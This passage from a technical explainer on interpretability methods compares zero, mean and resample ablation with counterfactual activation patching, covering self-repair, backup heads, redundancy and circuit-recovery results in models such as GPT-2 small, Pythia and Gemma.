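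Overlap between circuits is only part of the explanation, because ablating components found in only one task's circuit also harms other tasks. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, using a stricter rule under which a component had to appear for every example. Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. But ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant but insufficient by themselves.

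The amount removed is probably part of the reason. The addition circuit for an average example contained 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. A language model with almost no working MLP blocks can probably do none of these tasks, and once accuracy is as low as it can go, it doesn't matter which task's circuit was removed. This also weakens the matched control, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit for a random set to match the number inside it. Results from smaller circuits give some support to this explanation. When Li and Subramani limited the circuits to the top 1% of components, between 3 and 12 per example, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but at 5% most gaps were close to zero.

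The rerun with mean ablation rules out the arbitrary value of zero as the main cause of the harm to other tasks. If it were the main cause, using averages instead should have reduced the harm and widened the gap. For heads and MLP blocks, the gap rose by only 0.9 points with EAP-IG and 1.5 with RelP, and the drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. But mean ablation also removes everything that varies in a component, so the rerun can't show whether a more selective removal would have spared the other tasks.

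A better test would be to replace each circuit's activations with those from the corrupted partners, the same contrast that Li and Subramani used to find the circuit. If patching the addition circuit changed the answers to sums but not to the science questions, then zeroing had disrupted more than the circuit's role in addition. If patching disrupted both, the components carry what both tasks need. Li and Subramani mention this kind of replacement as an alternative, but they report results only for zero and mean ablation.

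### Are smaller units more precise?

At the level of single neurons, the specificity gap was almost 30 points with the same tasks, scoring methods and replacement value, so zero ablation can be fairly specific when the units are small. Circuits for different tasks also shared very few neurons, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 except between the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark.

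This comparison changes the amount removed as well as the size of the unit. The neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B averaged 2,242 neurons, about 0.9% of the total, while ablating the circuits of heads and blocks removed most of the MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani built the neuron circuits from the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the gap fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP. So part of the improvement seems to come from removing less.

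Smaller units also make it harder to describe a task with one circuit. Li and Subramani calculated how much of each example's own circuit belonged to the circuit for the task. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for heads and blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Most of the neurons that mattered on one sum didn't matter on most others, so a fixed list of neurons leaves them out. On the names task, ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy, presumably because it contained few of the neurons the model used to pick out the name in any particular sentence.

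### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by finding the features themselves. In the version that Makelov and colleagues use, it converts an activation $a$ into feature strengths $f$ and then back into an approximate activation $\hat{a}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

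The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises large feature strengths, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. Zero is therefore the usual value for one of these features, whereas the rest of the network may rarely or never receive a zero from an ordinary neuron.

To zero-ablate feature $j$, a researcher subtracts its contribution, $f_j d_j$, where $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ is its direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). If the feature is off, $f_j = 0$ and the activation doesn't change. In the two-neuron example, removing the plural feature this way would leave the animal input at $(-0.5, 0.87)$, whereas zeroing the first neuron changed it. Mean ablation instead adds $(\bar{f}_j - f_j)d_j$, where $\bar{f}_j$ is the feature's average strength, so it changes the activation even when the feature is off.

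If a feature has a strength of 10 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.2. Zero ablation changes the feature by 10 on those 2% of tokens and leaves the rest alone. Mean ablation changes it by 9.8 on the same tokens and also adds 0.2 to the other 98%, where the feature was off. The average change per token is 0.2 for zero ablation and 0.39 for mean ablation. Zero ablation is therefore the smaller change for this feature, contrary to the usual advice to prefer the mean. That advice makes sense for components whose activations centre on a nonzero value.

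Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ablated single features in four models, both by zeroing them and by setting them to their mean, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. In 213 of 756 feature-task combinations, the feature was never active at the last token of the prompt, but zeroing it still had an appreciable estimated effect on the answer. Zeroing such a feature doesn't change the last token's activation at that layer, so it acts entirely through earlier tokens. Mean ablation produced no such cases because it added the feature at the last token.

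They also worked out what determines the size of the effect. Let $z_t$ be the feature's strength at position $t$ and $g_t$ the rate at which the output rises as the feature gets stronger there. To a first approximation, zero ablation changes the output by

$$-\sum_t \mathbb{E}[z_t g_t] = -\sum_t \mathbb{E}[z_t]\,\mathbb{E}[g_t] - \sum_t \mathrm{cov}(z_t, g_t).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the feature's average activation and the output's average sensitivity to it. The second depends on whether the feature is active on the same inputs where the output is sensitive to it. Mean ablation has the same second term, but its first term becomes $\sum_t (r_t - \mathbb{E}[z_t])\,\mathbb{E}[g_t]$, where $r_t$ is the replacement. This term would be zero if the replacement were the feature's exact average at each position. Guo and colleagues instead used the feature's average over the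 whole task, and the first term still outweighed the second in 48% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Much of the effect of mean ablation could therefore come from shifting the feature's average level at particular positions rather than from removing its information about the input.

The size of an edit was also a poor predictor of its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one feature raised this to only 0.353, while an edit a quarter of the size, zeroing a different feature, raised it to 0.403. This shows that a large edit can lie in a direction that hardly affects the answer. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because Guo and colleagues chose the prompt afterwards as an illustration.

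Guo and colleagues measured only the effect on each prompt's own answer. The best evidence on damage to other tasks comes from Li and Subramani, who repeated their experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features as the units. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, but ablating them was no more specific.

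Ablating another task's circuit of features or neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the two sets of science questions. The neuron circuits had almost no neurons in common, except those for the two sets of science questions, so overlap can't account for most of the damage from ablating them. Some features or neurons may help several tasks without ranking high enough to be included in each task's circuit.

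Feature circuits also varied from example to example, though slightly less than neuron circuits. On the names task, Li and Subramani zeroed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and the model still got every answer right. When they zeroed the features that mattered most on each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by between 12 and 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence's template and that the features that select the name differ between sentences.

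Ablating a feature can also leave behind information that ablating a whole component would remove. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, and researchers usually add the remaining error back so that the model behaves normally before the ablation. On Li and Subramani's prompts, this error accounted for 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Zeroing a feature doesn't change the error, so later layers can still use any information about the same property that the autoencoder failed to capture.

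## Which important components can they miss?

Ablation can miss important components when a network has redundancy. A network with two ways of producing an answer can lose either one and still get the answer right, so ablating one component at a time may reveal neither. Side effects can cause the opposite error, making an unimportant component look important.

### Causes that are each sufficient

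Suppose two components have activations $a$ and $b$, and the output is

$$y = \max(a, b).$$

On some input both activations equal 1.

| Components set to zero | Output $y$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The first | 1 |
| The second | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

When either of two components can produce the whole output alone, a researcher who zeroes them one at a time sees no change and leaves both off the list of important components. Each test correctly shows that the network doesn't need one component while the other is intact, but the network still needs at least one of them.

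Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's makes a difference only if somebody stops hers.

In 2024, Mueller could cite preemption in large language models but no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. When components have similar effects, those effects often add up, so removing one component measurably lowers the total.

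Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong redundancy in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Ye selected components that mattered little when ablated even though the loss was sensitive to their weights, as shown by their large gradients. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating a network's whole group lowered it by 43.8. In one network, accuracy rose by half a point on average when Ye removed these components one at a time, but fell from 73% to zero when Ye removed them together. Each network had three or four such attention heads on average, so adding up their separate effects would predict a drop of about 11 points, roughly a quarter of the actual drop. Ye reports that the joint damage was 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the whole group with a single component.

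Pretrained language models show a similar pattern for induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to what followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models got from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating 443 heads removed 97.1% of it.

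### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how later layers respond to an ablation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, and the study measured each layer's importance in two ways.

The total effect is the usual result of an ablation. To measure it, McGrath and colleagues resample-ablated each layer, using 15 other prompts, and recorded the change in the preferred token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The direct effect is only what the layer adds to that logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate this effect by passing the layer's output alone through the model's final step, with the normalisation scale fixed at its ordinary value.

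For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less.

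These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. The model responded this way even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing models to develop backups.

### Self-repair of single heads

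Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in single heads and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60% of what the head contributed. A researcher who ignores effects below 0.3 would miss this head.

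Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads across several model families, but its size varied erratically between tokens. The model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and on some tokens it did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between how much the head contributed and how much removing it hurt performance.

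Two mechanisms explained part of the repair. One was rescaling by normalisation, which made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication. The other was neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In more than 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but the neuron responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

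Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still help find circuits despite self-repair. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they can lose much of their measured effect and still stand out. Ablation is most likely to miss components that are near the threshold or happen to be fully repaired on the task being studied.

### Newer measurements

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's margin (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their ordinary outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much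 damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on similar sentences. They zeroed heads that support the right name until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct support, then repeated the ablation while freezing the main heads that respond to it. These included suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name that earlier layers favour.

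| Model | Direct support removed | Fall in margin | Fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smallest models, the margin rose slightly after the ablation. A researcher who looked only at the drop in performance would have dismissed the heads that contributed most. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the lost support showed up as a lower margin. One reason is that the suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing their suppression could offset less of the loss. The larger models still had protective heads, as the last column shows, but their combined response restored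 less.

These figures come from one task with fixed templates, so they don't establish that ablation generally misses less in large models. But they are a reason for caution about lists of components from small models, which researchers often choose because experiments on them take little compute.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time and oppose it less when it weakens. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that does nothing until another one fails.

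They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a range of values and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons have their natural activations, 0 at the midpoint between a true statement and its false partner, and −1 at the partner's activations. The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. For example, a component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$ contributes −0.3 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0.1 when the core signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$). The component follows the same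 rule in both cases, even though the change looks like compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues found steady slopes in 68 of the 81 components they tested, of which 52 were counterweights. A component that switched on after a failure would instead give a flat line followed by a jump. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers chose components whose weights favour words about truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

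The same scale shows how the apparent amount of self-repair depends on the replacement value:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $v$ is the replacement, $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the current one. Take the component from the earlier worked example, which outputs 11 for singular subjects and 9 for plural ones. On a singular subject, replacing 11 with the mean of 10 gives $\lambda = 0$, and replacing it with 9 gives −1. Replacing it with zero gives −10, so the spoofed signal is ten times the one for a plural subject.

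Counterweights are easier to find than true backups. Ablating a counterweight in the intact model improves performance, so a researcher will notice it if the search counts improvements as well as drops. A dormant backup gives no such sign. Gong and colleagues prove that it can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component by anything measured on that component in the intact model. A simple function shows how:

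$$y = s + (1 - s)\,b + 0 \cdot n.$$

Let $s$, $b$ and $n$ all equal 1. Zeroing $b$ or $n$, or changing either slightly, leaves $y$ at 1. Once $s$ is zero, $y$ equals $b$, so $b$ is now essential and $n$ is still irrelevant.

Only some of the known backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to become more important when the name movers are removed. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that removing the name movers raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31. The effects of three others changed by at most 0.02, so these heads were already contributing about as much in the intact model.

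### Cancelling effects and hidden steps

Cancellation, like redundancy, can make the effect of an ablation small. McGrath and colleagues describe an extreme form in which one component contributes $x$ and a later one contributes $-x$. The sum is zero both before and after the ablation, so the total effect doesn't reveal the first component, however large $x$ is. This may not matter for predicting the output on those inputs, but it matters for understanding how the network computes the output, or for predicting what will happen on inputs where the cancellation fails.

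Ablation can also miss components that shape an intermediate step. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component in a network can strongly affect a later one that matters for the answer while hardly changing the answer itself.

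Mueller found such hidden steps in Pythia-70M, a small model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric. The new circuit included features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the test texts more than the general mechanism. Changing the metric can recover missing steps, but a researcher must choose which intermediate activation to explain, and the number of activations to explain can grow quickly.

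### Removing sets of components

The most direct way to handle redundancy is to ablate components together, as in the last row of the first table, but there can be too many sets to test. A model with $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ subsets in all. The table assumes one second per test.

| Sets to test | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of heads in GPT-2 small (144 heads) | 10,296 | 3 hours |
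| Sets of four heads in GPT-2 small | 17.2 million | 199 days |
| Pairs of heads in Pythia-2.8B (1,024 heads) | 523,776 | 6 days |
| Sets of three heads in Pythia-2.8B | 178 million | 5.7 years |
| Pairs of neurons in a model with 229,376 | 26.3 billion | 834 years |

Testing every pair of heads is feasible, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small were most apparent after three other heads were removed. Finding three heads and one backup without knowing in advance which heads matter means testing sets of four. Faster hardware would make somewhat larger sets feasible, but each additional head multiplies the number of sets to test.

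Gong and colleagues avoid the search by starting from an already known group of components. Their method ablates each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once with the known group removed, and ranks components by how much their effect grows. The number of tests therefore grows linearly with the number of components. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. When they started from the wrong three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

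The method thus depends on finding the first group by other means. In the function above, ablating $s$ alone also leaves the output at 1, so single ablations would provide no starting point. The evidence beyond GPT-2 small is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.123 with the repair each head carried out. In eight other models, induction heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

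### Freezing and restoring

Another remedy is to freeze everything after the ablated component at its ordinary output. Later components then can't compensate, so the experiment measures the direct effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example, it would give the full 0.5 instead of 0.2. But it misses components that work through others. A head that carries the number of "key" forward for a later head to use has no direct effect on the verb, and in Chinchilla the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

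Freezing only some of the later components can itself add damage. In Pythia-2.8B, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues ablated heads that gave 0.888 logits of direct support. With the responding heads frozen, the margin fell by 1.770, which is a poor estimate of what the ablated heads contributed.

A researcher can also reverse the experiment by starting from a run without the behaviour and restoring one component at a time. If the output is $\max(a, b)$ and both activations start at zero, restoring either one raises the output to 1, so the test finds both. But if the output is $\min(a, b)$, restoring only one leaves the output at 0, whereas removing either from the intact run lowers it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates. They recommend combining a search by removal with a search by restoration,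 which takes far less computation than testing every combination. However, the starting run usually comes from an altered prompt, which loses some of the convenience of an input-independent method.

Chen and colleagues also explain why a search that removes components permanently can give different answers on different runs. With an OR gate, the search removes whichever component it tests first. The other then becomes necessary and stays in the circuit, although both do the same job.

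### Recall and redundancy in patching

Total ablation has high recall for the information within a component, but it can still miss redundant components. Counterfactual patching can miss them too, because a more precise replacement value doesn't stop other components from supplying the same answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, using altered prompts in which no name is repeated. Restoring one name-mover head's original activation in a run on the altered prompt raised the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Replacing the same head's activation in a run on the original prompt lowered the margin by only 0.294, ranking it twelfth. The difference of 2.281 reflects how much less the model depends on this head when the rest of the network is also processing the original prompt.

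Patching many heads together can be just as misleading. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit pushed the output towards the right name while the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong one once the circuit was patched. A larger drop therefore doesn't always mean that the patch covered more of the important components.

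## What do input-specific interventions find instead?

Counterfactual patching replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on a matched input. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues describe it as having high precision and low recall, the reverse of ablation. It has both properties because whatever the two inputs share stays in place during the intervention.

### From "The keys" to "The key"

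To patch one attention head, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The keys" and store the head's activation at each token position.
2. Run the model on "The key" and record the metric, $p(\text{is}) - p(\text{are})$.
3. Run the model on "The key" again, write the stored activation over the head's own, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the metric again and subtract it from the value in step 2.

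In the earlier invented example, the metric was 0.50 on "The key" and replacing the head's output lowered it to 0.20, an effect of 0.30. Suppose the replacement came from "The keys", where the metric is −0.50. Patching every component at once would lower the metric from 0.50 to −0.50, an effect of 1.00, so this head alone produces 30% of the full change. The effects of separate heads don't have to add up to 100%, because later components can compensate for some of them.

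Both phrases begin with "The". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that position are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. In both runs, the noun follows an article and names the same object. A component that responds only to these shared facts also has the same activation there in both runs.

A simple approximation shows how this differs from zero ablation. Let $a$ be a component's activation on "The key", $a'$ its activation on "The keys", and $\partial m / \partial a$ the rate at which the metric $m$ rises with the activation. For small changes, the effects are roughly

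$$\text{patching: } (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{zero ablation: } a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The table applies the formulas to three invented components.

| Component | On "The key" | On "The keys" | Rate | Effect of patching | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries grammatical number | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Detects that a verb is due | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
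| Does both | 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Zero ablation ranks the pure number component last, while patching ranks it first and gives the verb detector no effect at all.

An effect under patching doesn't prove that a component carries grammatical number. "Key" can be an adjective, as in "The key question", and "keys" can't, so a component that helps predict a noun after "The key" might also respond to the swap. Averaging over many nouns reduces the influence of such incidental differences, but patching is less precise when the paired inputs differ in more than number.

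If a component carries little besides the contrast, patching and ablating it should have the same effect. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports such a case in a model that is given sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Patching the heads responsible for the extra one with their activations from ordinary sums made the model give the ordinary answer every time. So did zeroing those heads or setting them to their average over 100 ordinary sums. Zero ablation was precise in this case, since it removed the extra one and the model still added correctly.

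### What a contrast hides

The verb detector in the table matters to the task because without it the model would be less likely to produce any verb after "The key". But patching replaces a 5 with a 5, so it has zero effect however important the component is. Adding more pairs of singular and plural nouns wouldn't reveal the detector, because a verb should follow all of them.

A different partner prompt could reveal the verb detector. The next word after "The old" is usually a noun, so the detector's activation should be low there. Patching that activation into a run on "The key" should lower $p(\text{is}) + p(\text{are})$. But to choose this new partner and metric, a researcher must already suspect that the model detects upcoming verbs, which zeroing the component doesn't require.

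The same problem arises in the *MIB* benchmark, where Mueller and colleagues provide partner prompts for school science questions. One question asks how a tiger gets its stripes and offers four answers. Its partners keep the question and change the order of the answers, their labels, or both. Because the question comes before the answers, everything the model computes while reading it is identical in both runs. If the model already recalls then that stripes are inherited, no patch between these prompts can detect it. Such patches can show how the model finds the letter of the right answer but may reveal little about how it knows the answer.

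### The cost of writing pairs

*MIB* has only these partners for the science questions because those questions vary too much to share a template. Mueller and colleagues wrote more kinds of partner for simpler tasks: seven for sums, eight for the sentences about Mary and John, and nine for multiple-choice questions about colours.

Addition shows why one kind of partner is seldom enough. In 27 + 64 = 91, replacing 27 with 24 changes the answer to 88, but it also removes the carried ten. A component that responds to this swap could represent the last digit, the carried ten or the whole answer. To tell these apart, we need other partners that change one of them and keep the others fixed.

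In their survey, Mueller and colleagues argue that patching works best for contrasts with two values, and may only be principled for those. English grammatical number has two values, so the obvious partner of "The key" is "The keys", but a country has no obvious opposite. Suppose a researcher studies how a model recalls capitals by replacing France with Italy. A component that represents the continent should not change, because both countries are in Europe, but it should change if Japan replaces France. To cover every relevant difference, researchers have to list the possible values, as they did with pronouns and occupations in an early study of gender bias.

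The partner should also be a prompt the model can answer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smaller models in *MIB*, answers 73% of the easier science questions correctly when the options are labelled A to D. When the labels are random letters, it answers 26% correctly, about as well as guessing. Patching from the random-letter prompts inserts activations from runs in which the model mostly fails.

### Recovering published circuits

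An early comparison of replacement values used circuits that human analysts had already identified. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from a model's output through the connections between components. It overwrites the value each connection carries and permanently removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with replacement values taken from corrupted prompts, and again with zeros. They scored how well it separated the connections in each published circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

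| Task | Corrupted prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Compiled network: proportion of x's in a list | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled network: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The first three tasks use trained language models, and corrupted prompts did better on all of them. A method that learns which components to keep depended even more on the choice of replacement, scoring 0.81 to 0.94 with corrupted prompts but 0.16 to 0.49 with zeros. A third method, which ranks components by gradients, scored almost the same with either replacement.

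These scores combine missed connections with wrongly included ones, so they don't show which error zero ablation caused. On the Python task, with the same threshold, ACDC kept 98 connections using corrupted prompts and 177 using zeros. The published circuit has 37, so precision was at most 38% and 21%, respectively. This supports the claim that zero ablation is imprecise, but it comes from one threshold on one task.

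Conmy and colleagues also searched for circuits in a network whose weights they had shuffled. Shuffling destroys the ability the network learned in training, so any apparent circuit for that ability is a false positive. Two of the three methods were prone to these false positives when they used zeros, and one of the two was also prone to them, though less so, when it used corrupted prompts. The third method, ACDC, was more resistant. These results again suggest that using zeros gives lower precision.

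The comparison favours prompts like those the analysts had used, and it also uses a broad contrast. For the sentences about Mary and John, the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names. A minimal pair would have changed less of the sentence and might have missed more of the circuit.

### Where zeros did better

The two compiled networks came from Tracr, so their circuits are known exactly. When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits without error at any threshold above zero. Zero is already the usual activation in such networks, which makes this result less surprising.

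Conmy and colleagues used other lists from the same dataset as the corrupted inputs. At first, ACDC missed every component that depended only on position. To reverse a list of four items, for example, the network has to copy the last item to the first place, whatever the items are. A component that computes which position to copy from has the same activation on every list of that length, just as the verb detector has the same activation on "The key" and "The keys". Conmy and colleagues therefore also randomised the position signals in the corrupted inputs, and the scores in the table include this correction.

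This is direct evidence that patching can have low recall, in a network where the right answer is known. The problem also isn't limited to minimal pairs, since the lists could differ in every item. The remaining low scores are harder to interpret because the scoring method makes a pessimistic assumption about results between the tested thresholds. A score of 0.200 therefore need not mean that ACDC systematically ranked the wrong connections higher.

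### Noise or a matched word?

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt, a matched replacement and random noise. They then restored one component's original activation at a time, which reverses the procedure above. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either replaced the landmark with "The Colosseum" or added noise to the vectors that represent its name at the model's input. The noise had three times the standard deviation of those vectors. Like an input-independent intervention, adding noise requires no partner prompt.

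The methods gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, at the last word of the landmark's name. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier researchers had interpreted as the place where the model retrieves the fact. Depending on how many blocks were restored at a time, this peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a matched landmark. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, the matched replacement gave the sharper result.

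They then used both methods to search for the heads that GPT-2 small uses in the sentences about Mary and John. They replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, or added noise to it. The table shows how many heads of each kind they found when they measured the probability of the right name. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

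| Role in the published circuit | Heads | Found with matched name | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Detect a repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Steer the copying heads away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower the probability of the right name | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Continue repeated text | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods found different sets of heads, but each found six of these 13 and none outside the published circuit. This result therefore doesn't support a general ranking of the methods.

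The choice of contrast probably explains part of the difference. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces another sentence with a repeated name, so a head that only registers that some name occurs twice would respond similarly to both sentences. The matched method found neither of the two heads that detect repetition. Noise removes the repetition by making the name unrecognisable, and the noise method found one of the two heads.

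Zhang and Nanda emphasise another reason, that noise disrupts how the model normally works. On ordinary prompts, the copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a matched replacement, they behaved the same way towards the new right name. After noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the copying heads, the model regained its whole preference for the original answer in the matched prompt (1.04 times its normal size), but only about half of it in the noisy prompt (0.49). The same heads therefore look about half as important under noise, apparently because other damaged signals still reach the copying heads.

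The experiment with noise also wrongly indicated that one head made performance worse, when it normally helps to detect the repeated name. This head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vectors directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

The fourth row of the table has a simpler explanation. After a matched replacement, the correct name from the original prompt had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. Under noise, the probability started at 0.13, so it could fall further. When Zhang and Nanda instead measured the difference between the two names' logits, both methods found both harmful heads.

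The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the first half of the sentence instead of the later repetition, almost every combination of method and metric found all three copying heads. A researcher who changed only the repetition would have missed most of these heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched replacements where possible and suggest trying several choices of words.

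Their concern about unnatural inputs also applies to ablation, but they tested noise at the input rather than constants written into components. The experiments therefore show how a poor replacement can mislead a search, but they don't measure the precision of zero or mean ablation.

### Networks with built-in circuits

Later tests used the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. They checked these networks by mean-ablating and zeroing each head and MLP block. Only components of the intended circuit affected the output when mean-ablated, but components outside it also did when zeroed.

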